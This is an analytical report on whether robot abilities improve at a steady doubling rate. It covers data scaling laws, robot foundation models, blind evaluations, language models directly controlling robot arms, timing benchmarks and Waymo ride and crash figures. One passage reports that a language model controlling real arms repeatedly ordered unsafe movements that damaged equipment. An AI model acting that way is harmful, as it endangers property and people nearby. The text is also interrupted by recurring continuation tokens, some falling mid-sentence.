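Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case for large-scale learning in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into their programs. But computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge in little more time than a typical project takes.

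Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in *A Better Lesson*. His more recent argument about touch implies that scale alone won't make robots dexterous.

Another objection concerns the supply of data. Sutton's argument depends on cheap computing, but *Physical AI* notes that a count of training computation leaves out the cost of collecting robot data. Black and colleagues think nobody could record enough examples to cover everything that might happen while a robot cleans a kitchen. Even if Sutton is right that methods that scale will do best in robotics, robots might improve at the pace of data collection rather than the pace at which chips improve.

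### A power law from pouring water

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a robot trained on a single task performed it in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar objects. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. One task was to pour water from a bottle into a mug and then put the bottle on a red coaster. Another was to place a computer mouse on its mat, facing forwards.

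The researchers trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, each with its own object. They then tested each policy five times in each of eight new places with new objects, and scored each step of the task out of three. Across all their experiments, they ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots.

Variety helped much more than repetition. With 32 places, performance stopped improving after about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. But it kept improving as the number of places grew, roughly according to a power law:

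gap = β · X^(−α)

The gap is the distance from a perfect score, X is the number of places, and α and β are constants. The gap plotted against X is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

On the mouse task, the robot scored about 93% after training in 32 places, and Lin and colleagues predicted that it would need 1,191 places to reach 99%. Based on these two figures, α is about 0.53, so each halving of the gap to a perfect score takes 3.7 times as many places.

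| Training places, each with its own object | Gap from a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 32 | 6.7% |
| 120 | 3.3% |
| 440 | 1.7% |
| 1,191 | 1.0% |

The power law relates the gap to the amount of data, so converting it to a growth rate over time requires knowing how fast the data grow. If the data double every T months, the gap halves every T/α months. With α at 0.53, data that double every year halve the gap about every 23 months. If the rate of uncorrected failures falls in proportion to the gap, the length of job a robot can finish also doubles every 23 months. Physical ability would then grow exponentially, but with nearly twice the doubling time of the data, which is consistent with the version of the embodiment objection that predicts a slower rate.

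Progress is much slower if collectors add the same amount of data each year. A team that achieved its first halving in one year would need nearly four more years for the second.

The study cannot rule out a ceiling on performance either. Lin and colleagues had only six data points, too few to estimate any error that would remain however much data they collected, so they left it out of their formula. They also tested only single skills, though these took little time to teach. Four people spent one afternoon recording demonstrations of towel folding and unplugging a charger, and the resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in new places.

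### Half a million hours

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model that the start-up Generalist AI trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation in homes, warehouses and workplaces. This is 27 times the 10,000 hours on which Goldberg based his estimate of the data gap. All the results here are the company's own. It found that the error in predicting the next movement followed a power law in the amount of training data. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving, so data and model size have to grow together.

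Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often did not correspond to performance on real robots. Generalist AI therefore also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and success rates rose with more pretraining.

The company announced a successor, GEN-1, in April 2026. By then it had more than 500,000 hours of data, recorded by devices that people wore while they worked. The first stage of training used no robot data at all, and each new task then needed about one hour of it. Generalist AI reports these success rates:

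| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% in five months, equivalent to halving about once a month. These results don't justify extrapolating that trend, because the company chose the tasks and acknowledges that some others it tried did not reach 99% success.

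More data can't explain most of the improvement. The dataset almost doubled, and by Lin and colleagues' exponent that would remove less than a third of the failures. Generalist AI also credits better training methods, reinforcement learning and changes to how the model runs. New methods can therefore improve robots much faster than a data scaling law predicts, but we can't use the law to predict when the next new method will arrive.

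It isn't clear that Generalist AI's data are growing exponentially. In November 2025 the company was collecting 10,000 hours a week. Five months at that rate would add about 220,000 hours, close to the increase it reported. At the same rate, the next doubling would take almost a year. The company said that collection was accelerating, though, so that doubling may come sooner.

In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Brief training on five minutes of examples raised this to 83%. These percentages are lower than the company's earlier ones, but its robots didn't necessarily get worse, because learning from one example is a new ability. The company's three announcements therefore can't form a single trend line.

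### Bigger models and a law that bends

The academic paper *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports that performance on real robots was still rising at 20,000 hours of data from two-armed machines.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the vision-language model instead, from 2 billion parameters to 552 billion. The largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time with ten demonstrations, while the smallest succeeded 85.6% of the time with 50. Progress in digital AI can therefore speed up robotics, because a robot's developer can start from a better general model and collect less data. But it took about eight doublings in size to save only a little over two doublings in demonstrations. The largest model also needed about a fifth of a second to produce each chunk, twice the response time of the Physical Intelligence model that Patel described.

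Even the power law may be too simple. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies models that predict what will follow from a robot's movements. Its researchers fitted several curves to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and checked which best predicted the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. The winner was

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

Here L is the prediction error, C the training computation and E the error that remains however much computation is used. In an ordinary power law, γ is zero, and each doubling of computation cuts the error above E by the same percentage. The ordinary power law's predictions were two to three times further off. An analyst who assumed a constant exponent would therefore have misjudged the larger models, although the test did not directly measure how well a robot does its job.

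Some evidence suggests that better predictions carry over to behaviour. *Physical AI* describes a 2025 study that used 500,000 hours of driving data. Prediction error followed a power law, and performance also improved in settings where the system's own actions affected what happened next.

Existing scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, or extra computation during a single attempt. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that they do not cover a robot that keeps acquiring skills on the job, which makes later tasks easier to learn. Goldberg and Levine's hopes for a data flywheel depend on a similar process, so these laws leave out the mechanism most likely to speed up physical progress.

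### Kitchens the robot had never seen

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms, with ten trials per task, and many tasks took two to five minutes. The score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned 50%. Black and colleagues report consistent success in all three homes.

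Ten trials give only a rough measurement of a robot's success rate. If the robot succeeds eight times, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The company also trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, so unfamiliar surroundings were probably no longer its main difficulty, and adding more homes alone might help little.

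In a simpler test, the robot had to pick up particular objects and put them away. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), reports success rates of 83% for familiar kinds of object and 94% for unfamiliar ones. The rate for unfamiliar objects fell to 74% without web data in training, and to 31% without recordings from robot arms fixed in place in other homes. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing housework. Data from other sources partly made up for this shortage, but most of the benefit came from data recorded by other robots.

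Black and colleagues found that the robot performed slightly better when it chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. This is evidence against the idea that a machine can't work out its next step from the situation, at least when tidying a room. The robot still made some odd choices, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

A year later the company tested whether a new model could combine skills it had already learned. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a large two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts even though the company had never collected folding data for that robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives the success rate as 80%. Expert human operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, did no better on their first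 attempt with the same robot.

The same model only partly succeeded when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence had found only a few related recordings in the model's training data and took the result as a sign that the model was recombining skills. The Decoder objects that one of these recordings shows a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The company concedes that, with so much training data, it can hardly tell which tasks are truly new. A high success rate on tasks that nearly copy old ones would be a poor predictor of how the model performs in an unfamiliar kitchen.

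The lengths of Physical Intelligence's demonstrations show no obvious doubling. In April 2025 π0.5 could carry out household jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, and in March 2026 the company announced a memory system for "complex tasks longer than ten minutes". But these durations are how long the robot takes, with no fixed success rate, and a person might do the same jobs much faster. They therefore can't be compared with METR's horizons, and they don't show that progress has stalled.

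In a post published by Physical Intelligence, a business that uses the company's models to pack orders says that success rates and speed improved with each generation from π0 to π0.6. This comes closer to a repeated measurement because the job stayed broadly the same, although the customer also helps promote the product.

### Blind tests at seven universities

Companies usually test their own robots on tasks they have chosen. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead tests policies at seven academic institutions, all using the same type of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better. The first round compared seven policies in 612 pairs of runs.

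To turn the preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from a standard formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Each θ is the ability of one policy. If A's ability is 1.1 higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A three times out of four. The researchers added terms for the difficulty of each kind of task, since evaluators can't learn which policy is better from a task that is impossible for both. They also tested every policy on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. They found that their method came closer to the resulting ranking than conventional testing at one site did.

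RoboArena isn't entirely independent of the companies, because several of its researchers also worked on π0.5, but blind testing makes favouritism difficult. The larger problem for measuring growth is that θ, like the Epoch index and Elo ratings, has no natural zero, so doubling has no meaning on its scale. Evaluators can also set harder tasks as robots improve, so average progress scores could stay flat while the robots got much better.

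### What would show a doubling

These studies show that robots improve with more varied data and larger models, often predictably over the range tested, but none shows a doubling trend in physical ability. The best repeated comparison, from GEN-0 to GEN-1, covers three tasks on only two dates, and two dates can't show whether the rate of improvement is steady.

A robot version of METR's chart would need a fixed set of physical tasks that take people from seconds to hours. Researchers would time skilled people doing each task by hand, then test the best policies every few months for several years. Each time, they would also rerun older policies with the same objects in the same rooms, to check that the test had not become easier. If a new robot body arrived, they would have to try the old policies on it where possible, to avoid mistaking better hardware for better learning. Evaluators from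 outside the companies would score the attempts blind.

The number of trials needed to detect an improvement grows quickly as robots become more reliable. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate falls from 50% to 25%, they need about 55 trials of each policy. If it falls from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 4,700. Running 4,700 trials takes about 16 hours per policy if the robot folds a box in 12 seconds, but about 16 days without a break if it does a five-minute kitchen job, plus the time someone spends resetting the kitchen between trials.

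## Experiments in which general language models control robots

The robot policies in the scaling experiments learned from recordings of movement, whereas a general language model has learned mainly from text, pictures and code, with no training for the particular robot it controls. If such a model can still operate a robot arm, and each new version does it better, then progress on computer tasks carries over to physical action without anyone first closing the robot data gap.

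The most direct test is direct control, in which the model chooses every movement itself. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested direct control on real robot arms with nine models released between July and October. The title refers to Sutton's claim that general methods do best as computing gets cheaper. Most of the team works at Robocurve, a young company that, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks.

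### Forty movements per attempt

Leet and colleagues used six of the 42 tabletop tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. The robot had to stack bowls, put three objects in a safe and close it, sort objects, cap a pen, pack and pour fruit, and stand bottles upright. It had two arms with simple grippers, a camera on each wrist and another overhead.

At each step the model receives new images and the positions of the arms. It outputs seven numbers per arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how wide it should open. Ordinary software converts these into joint angles and limits how far an arm can move at once. The attempt ends when the model stops, the hardware fails or the model has taken 40 actions.

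Some of the nine models ran at several levels of reasoning effort or service speed, which made 15 configurations. Each configuration tried every task 20 times, for a total of 1,800 attempts. Attempts earned partial credit, with 25% for one object in the safe, 50% for two, 75% for three, and 100% for then closing the lid. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model and one of the nine tested, graded the attempts from the camera footage.

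The best models averaged 45% to 48%, led by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 48.4%. Their scores came mostly from partly completed tasks. Only the bowl task went well. Five models completed it in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four models completed it in at most 25%.

Every model worked out that the bowls were too wide to grip across and had to be pinched by the side. But the sides were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The only reliable check was to try lifting. The stronger models did this consistently, while the weaker ones often misinterpreted the reading and wasted actions regrasping a bowl they already held. Both groups had the right plan but differed in how they handled what it left out, which is where Suchman located the difficulty.

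The models used up many of their allowed actions on missed grasps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol closed the gripper on nothing 64% and 59% of the time, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time but needed 6.7 actions to line up each grasp, a sixth of its allowed actions. The arms also sagged, and the cameras' viewing angles made objects seem slightly to one side of where they were. These faults caused every model to make mistakes, though the stronger models were better at noticing and compensating for them.

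When a strong model scored badly, it had usually done something it could not undo. Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen lid on its curved surface and launched it out of reach. In other attempts, an object ended up on the floor or the robot bumped the safe shut too early.

No model completed the bottle task. In 180 attempts by the best configuration of each model, the robot stood one bottle up six times and never stood up two. The set-up explains some of the failures, because the bottles were so far away that the arms had to stretch almost fully, and the interface let the gripper tilt by only about 34 degrees. But Leet and colleagues also note that models often failed to find strategies that suited the robot's limitations.

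### Does the score double every 54 days?

Leet and colleagues estimated a growth rate by fitting a trend line with METR's method, using only the configurations that had outscored everything released before or alongside them. They found a doubling time of 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5. Leaving out one of these configurations at a time gave estimates between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

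Much of that uncertainty comes from one close result, in which Gemini 4 Argon beat Opus 5.5 by 0.13 points. When Leet and colleagues resampled the attempts, Argon set a record in 45% of the samples, and the doubling time in those samples was around 53 days. In the other 55%, no model released after 22 September set a record, and the doubling time was around 42 days.

The short period is a bigger problem. At this rate a score doubles only 1.7 times in three months, whereas METR's first estimate covered more than ten doublings. The interval accounts for luck in the attempts but not for the possibility that these three months were atypical. One unusually good generation of models would produce the same steep line, just as a single large training run may explain part of Anthropic's faster year.

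Newer models also had more chances to set a record. Astra ran in four configurations and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. This could matter a lot, because Opus 5.5 scored 48.3% at extra-high reasoning effort and only 38.2% at high. Leet and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol only at high effort and Opus 5 only at medium, so some of the growth may come from running the later models at higher effort.

The AI grader is a smaller worry, because the slope would stay the same if Astra inflated every score by the same percentage. More lenient grading of Astra's own attempts or those of recent models would change the slope, but people could check for this by grading a sample of the videos.

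Finally, the score can't exceed 100%. One more doubling would take it from 48.4% to 96.8%, and at the fitted rate it would reach the maximum 56 days after the last record. Exponential growth in the score must therefore end almost immediately, however fast the models improve. The remaining doubling is also much harder than the earlier ones. If the score behaves like a success rate, going from 12% to 24% adds 0.84 to the log-odds and going from 24% to 48% adds 1.07, but going from 48% to 96% adds 3.26.

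For the same reason, comparing 53.9 days with METR's 3.6 months doesn't show that robots are improving twice as fast as programmers' tools. METR's horizon measures task length and has no upper limit. Doubling a score on six fixed tasks doesn't mean that the robot can do tasks twice as long.

The result is still evidence against the idea that general models improve only at tasks done on a computer, because new models did far better than old ones at the same tasks on the same type of robot. The long-run rate of improvement remains unknown.

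Speed and cost improved too. The best configuration completed 12.4 stages an hour in July and 54.4 in September, 4.4 times as many. The lowest cost per stage fell by a factor of 6.2, from $2.36 to $0.38. Fitted trends give a doubling time of 45.4 days for speed and a halving time of 23.2 days for cost. Leet and colleagues call these trends exploratory, and the speed trend is based on four record-setters and the cost trend on three.

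No single model achieved all of this. Astra set the speed record on OpenAI's "ultrafast" service, at a cost of $4.51 a stage. On the ordinary service at the same reasoning effort, it completed 31.5 stages an hour at $1.67 each, so part of the gain in speed came from paying for faster service. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the cheapest but took over four minutes per stage. Argon had the highest score but was the slowest. It sometimes left an arm stretched out for so long while it reasoned that the arm overheated and the attempt ended.

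### Ahead in simulation, stopped on the real robot

Leet and colleagues did not test any trained robot policies. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 50 times on each of RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks and compared its results with those of 40 published policies.

Astra completed 22.5% of its attempts, more than any of the policies. The best policy, DM0.5, completed 19.3%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 6.9%. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, completed only 0.9% with the same interface, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's success. The comparison was not quite fair, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and its scoring, which the policies had not received.

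Astra did better than the best policy on open-ended tasks, such as following a novel instruction, succeeding 31% of the time compared with 4.4%. On precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and the best policy 20.4%. Astra arranged number blocks to solve an equation in 40% of attempts, and no policy ever completed that task. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best policy did in 59% of attempts. In a task based on the tile game mahjong, Astra was seen choosing the correct tile but never completed the task, while the best policy completed it 90% of the time.

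Moravec's paradox predicts this pattern, which appears across whole categories of task. But the interface may explain part of it. Astra received images without depth measurements and could only move the gripper from one position to the next. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effects of these limits from those of a lack of physical understanding.

The researchers also tested how well Astra adjusts to altered images, coordinates and movements. Of eight pick-up problems that it could normally solve, it solved all eight with every camera image upside down, four with the coordinate system reversed, and three with a random error averaging 10 cm added to every movement. In one of the four successful attempts with reversed coordinates, it wrote on the fifth call that it had confused forward with back. Eight attempts per condition are too few to rank the difficulties, but Astra at least sometimes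 used the camera images to correct its actions.

Astra performed worse when given a demonstration of the task. On a matched set of problems, its success rate was 22.9% without a demonstration, 17.9% after one in images and gripper positions, and 12.9% after one in words. Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new scene, though the experiment did not establish the cause.

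Zhang and colleagues had to stop testing Astra on real robots because it repeatedly ordered unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts they kept, one succeeded completely. That sample is too small and too selective to give a success rate, but it is a reason not to treat the simulated ranking as a measure of usefulness. Leet and colleagues later put Astra through 480 attempts on real arms with software that capped each movement, so safety may depend on such limits as much as on the model.

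### Other ways to connect a model to a robot

How much a model can do with a robot depends heavily on the controls it is given. In July, two months before Astra's release, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, compared several control arrangements in simulation. When the models controlled an arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove.

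A small tool let the model move a red cross over the picture from the gripper's camera and look up which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which contain similar information spread over the whole image, made little difference. The success rate rose fivefold with no change to the model, which is a reason for caution about any trend in which the interface also changes.

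Berman and colleagues then gave the models a trained robot policy to supervise. The policy proposed each movement, and the model could accept, alter or replace it. Every model did much better than when controlling the robot directly, but worse than the policy alone, because the models interfered with good proposals. Supervision helped on three new tasks that the policy could never complete, and Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a newer model, which must recognise when to step in and when to hand control back.

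Legged robots are harder to control because they can fall over. Balancing takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue at most 0.4, roughly 200 times too few. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models generated each command, and most still did badly. Several did better by writing a program that responded to the robot's movements without further input from the model, and kept a robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds. No model got a humanoid robot up from the floor.

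Their combined score for all these abilities, apart from high-level navigation, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 0.389 for Mythos Preview, from April 2026. That is a 3.4-fold rise in about eleven months, or a doubling about every six months. This is much slower than doubling every 53.9 days, though two models can't establish a trend and this score is bounded too.

Language models can also control a real robot arm by writing programs. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) let Astra write and run code during the task, measure depth with a wrist camera and take up to two hours. The times and costs in the table are averages over successful attempts.

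| Task | Successes | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts shown in a video | 8 of 10 | 37 | $17 |
| Build a block pyramid from a picture | 10 of 10 | 22 | $12 |
| Build two block towers from a picture | 10 of 10 | 21 | $10 |
| Build a six-block tower from a picture | 9 of 10 | 28 | $15 |
| Turn six dice to show a given number | 10 of 10 | 38 | $21 |
| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11 | $8 |
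| Fold a towel, one step after another | 5 of 5 | 51 | $24 |
| Fold both ends of a towel at once | 3 of 5 | 21 | $7 |

Seven of the eight success rates are 80% or higher, whereas completed tasks were fairly rare in the study by Leet and colleagues. The tasks and equipment differ, but how long the models could keep trying probably explains a large part of the gap. Leet and colleagues' models rarely got stuck and mostly ran out of actions, while Jia and colleagues gave theirs time to keep trying. The samples are small, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 69%.

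Jia and colleagues also ran something close to a controlled test of Suchman's argument about plans. A rival method called ASPIRE used the same model to write a program in advance, refined it in simulation and on the real robot, and then froze it. The frozen program built the pyramid in all 25 simulated trials but in only one of ten real ones. Astra, which revised its actions as it went, built it ten times out of ten. Jia and colleagues developed the winning method and also adapted ASPIRE to their robot, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the frozen program usually failed on the real robot, as Suchman would have expected, and the revisions that succeeded came from a language model with no trained robot policy.

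Improvising takes time. In one assembly run of 48.6 minutes, planning and reasoning took 68% of the time and movement 24%. A faster version of the system used the same model but grouped routine steps together and reused measurements. It cut the average assembly time from 37 minutes to under eight and the average cost from $17 to $4, and it succeeded in all five attempts.

Strong general models might also ease the shortage of robot data. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and used them to train Qwen3.6, a smaller model that anyone can download. On tasks it wasn't trained on, Qwen3.6's success rate rose from 0.8% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. Such data contain only what a simulator can reproduce, so they don't fill the gap in touch data that worries Brooks.

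Precise movement remains a weakness even when a model writes code. Anthropic reports that its latest Claude models struggled to make a robot dog move a beach ball to the intended spot. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write a program to make two simulated robot hands play the piano. After 33 tries, it scored 0.90 out of 1 on "Twinkle, Twinkle", slightly above a reference policy trained by reinforcement learning. After 150 tries at an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, it had reached 0.60.

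### When the world doesn't wait

Milk on a stove keeps heating while a model computes its next action, whereas a block tower stays as it was. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated benchmark of 18 tasks in which the robot must act during a limited interval, called an action window. For example, it must join a handle before the glue dries or catch a cup before it lands.

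The simulated clock keeps running while the model computes. The researchers can also count only a tenth or a hundredth of the model's computing time, as if it ran on a faster machine, while the arms move at their normal speed. The table gives the scores for GPT-6.1 Sol controlling the arms directly and for people operating the same simulated arms remotely.

| How the window opens | Average length | Model, real speed | Model, 10 times faster | Model, 100 times faster | People, real speed |
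|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own action opens it | 21.8 s | 0% | 27.8% | 41.7% | 91.1% |
| Visible signs come first | 18.1 s | 0% | 30.6% | 44.4% | 97.8% |
| Without warning | 2.2 s | 0% | 11.6% | 52.3% | 67.2% |
| All tasks | | 0% | 23.3% | 46.1% | 85.4% |

The zeros occurred because the model decided too slowly. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 12 seconds per decision, so it could make fewer than two decisions in a 21.8-second window, even before counting any movement. If computation were ten times faster, it could make 18. A model that scores zero may therefore already have much of the skill a task requires, and to that extent timing is a computing problem that faster chips, smaller models or shorter reasoning could solve.

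If response speed doubled every year, a hundredfold speed-up would take between six and seven years. It would take ten months if speed doubled every 45.4 days, the exploratory estimate from Leet and colleagues, but that estimate includes the gain from buying a faster service, and the rate can't continue once the arms' movements take up most of the time. Developers may also use faster computing to run larger models or allow longer reasoning, as Patel's tradeoff implies. They could cut the reasoning instead, but the time horizons of models that answer without reasoning have doubled only a third as often.

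Speed is only part of the problem. At a hundred times the model's real speed, a decision takes about an eighth of a second, which is negligible in a window of 20 seconds. The model still failed more than half of those tasks. People succeeded at over 90% of them with the same arms, so the arms were quick enough. Zhan and colleagues also told the model when the window had opened and how much time was left. With short decision delays, this raised its score only from 50% to 58%.

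In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish more explicitly between being too slow for a task and being unable to do it. Their 60 simulated tasks include closing a tap when the water reaches the right level and pressing an emergency stop. They scored each system on whether it finished the task at all, whether it met the time limits when the simulator paused during computation, and whether it met them when the simulator kept running.

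| System | Finishes the job | On time, clock paused | On time, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.8% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.5% | 13.7% | 1.0% |
| π0.5, trained on 45 of the tasks | 12.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |

The language models lost most of their successes on timed tasks because they took too long to think. But Astra failed more than three quarters of the tasks even with no time limit, so inability caused more of its failures than slowness did. Human operators completed every task and met the time limits in 96% of attempts.

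Zhao and colleagues then varied how fast a model wrote its answers, from 35 to 3,000 tokens a second. Astra's success rate with the clock running rose from 5.7% to 18.0%, almost its score with the clock paused, and most of the gain came below 1,000 tokens a second. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a weaker model, stayed near zero at every speed, so faster computing helps a model only as far as its existing skill allows.

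The trained policy, π0.5, had the opposite weakness. It responded quickly enough to keep most of its successes in real time, but it completed none of the 15 tasks that Zhao and colleagues left out of its training. It had also learned the timing of its demonstrations instead of the reason for it. In one laboratory task, the robot had to lift an object out of a liquid after a stated interval, which was always 12 seconds in training. When the instruction changed to 15 seconds, the robot should have lifted the object 19 seconds into the attempt, but it lifted it after 16.1 seconds, as it had in training, and failed all ten times. It was following a fixed rule, like Dreyfus's learner driver, and a faster computer would not correct that.

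## Self-driving cars and robots in commercial use

Driving has the same timing problem as the simulated tasks, because traffic keeps moving while the computer works out what to do, and it also puts people at risk. Self-driving has one of the longest public records of any attempt to automate physical work in an open setting. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered just over seven miles of a course about 140 miles long. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007 six finished a course through a mock town among other moving cars. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo.

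Anyone extending that line would have expected driverless cars within a few years, and many executives did. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts that industry leaders made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none of those had come true. His standard is strict, because he doesn't call a car self-driving if people help it remotely.

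### A bet that came due in March 2026

The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010) records a bet about self-driving cars that the writers Timothy B. Lee and Ryan Avent made that year. Avent thought an infant daughter would never need to learn to drive. Lee bet $500 that on her 16th birthday, in 2026, a person without a licence would not be able to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia and sleep until it arrived. The car had to be commercially available, and nobody could guide it from inside or "over the air".

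Lee won the bet, but not for the reasons given in 2010. National Review quoted Lee as arguing then that juries would punish car makers for crashes and that timid regulators would delay approval beyond 2026. On *AI Summer*, the podcast where Lee and Avent reviewed the bet, Lee and Ball said that logistics and the many rare situations cars encounter did more to slow Waymo.

Avent lost the bet, but the loss is weaker evidence against the cars' driving ability than it seems. When the bet came due, Waymo was giving 500,000 driverless rides a week in ten markets, but Washington and Philadelphia were not among them. Avent would have won a bet about a trip across San Francisco, unless Lee had insisted on the ban on remote help. Waymo now lets 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville ride alone on a parent's account, so a 16-year-old there already has less need to learn to drive.

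### Rides, cars and cities

Waymo's weekly paid rides are the obvious series to check for a doubling. The first and last figures in the table come from Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, the second from Quartz, and the third from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

| Date | Paid rides per week | Time per doubling since the row above |
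|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |

Over the whole 22 months, rides doubled every 6.6 months on average, close to METR's original figure for software. But each doubling took longer than the one before.

The record since March is less clear. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives "more than 500,000" Waymo rides a week in early November, but this is only a lower bound. Such figures are also rough. Sacra gives 450,000 for December 2025, while Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) gives about 400,000 two months later. The title of a September post by Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, raises the possibility of about 920,000 a week. That looks too high, because California accounted for roughly two thirds of Waymo's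 rides in the spring and rides there have grown little since. Rides in the other states would have had to more than triple in about six months.

California's figures are more reliable because operators must file them with the state regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double every 20 months. Growth slowed partly because Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began to return them only at the end of July.

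None of these rates measures how well the cars drive. Waymo grew from about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 to about 4,000 in November 2026, and from three cities at the start of 2025 to 14. In spring 2025 each car gave roughly 170 rides a week. At that rate, the current fleet would give about 670,000. If the actual total is no higher than that, the whole increase in rides since then came from adding cars. A company can add cars without improving its software, or improve its software while demand stays flat. In California, the share of miles that Waymo's cars drove without a passenger rose from 41% in the second quarter to 48% in the third, which suggests that the fleet there grew faster than demand.

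### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crash rates are closer to a measure of skill. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers on surface streets in five metropolitan areas, where its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers.

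The human figure is adjusted upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Chance matters less here, since the reduction is based on roughly 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 85%. For serious injuries the reduction is 95%, but it is based on only about three crashes against an expected 58, so the interval is wider, from about 85% to 99%.

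Several other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises most of them, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the insurance figures.

| Comparison | Miles | What it counts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024, peer-reviewed | 7.1 million | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% |
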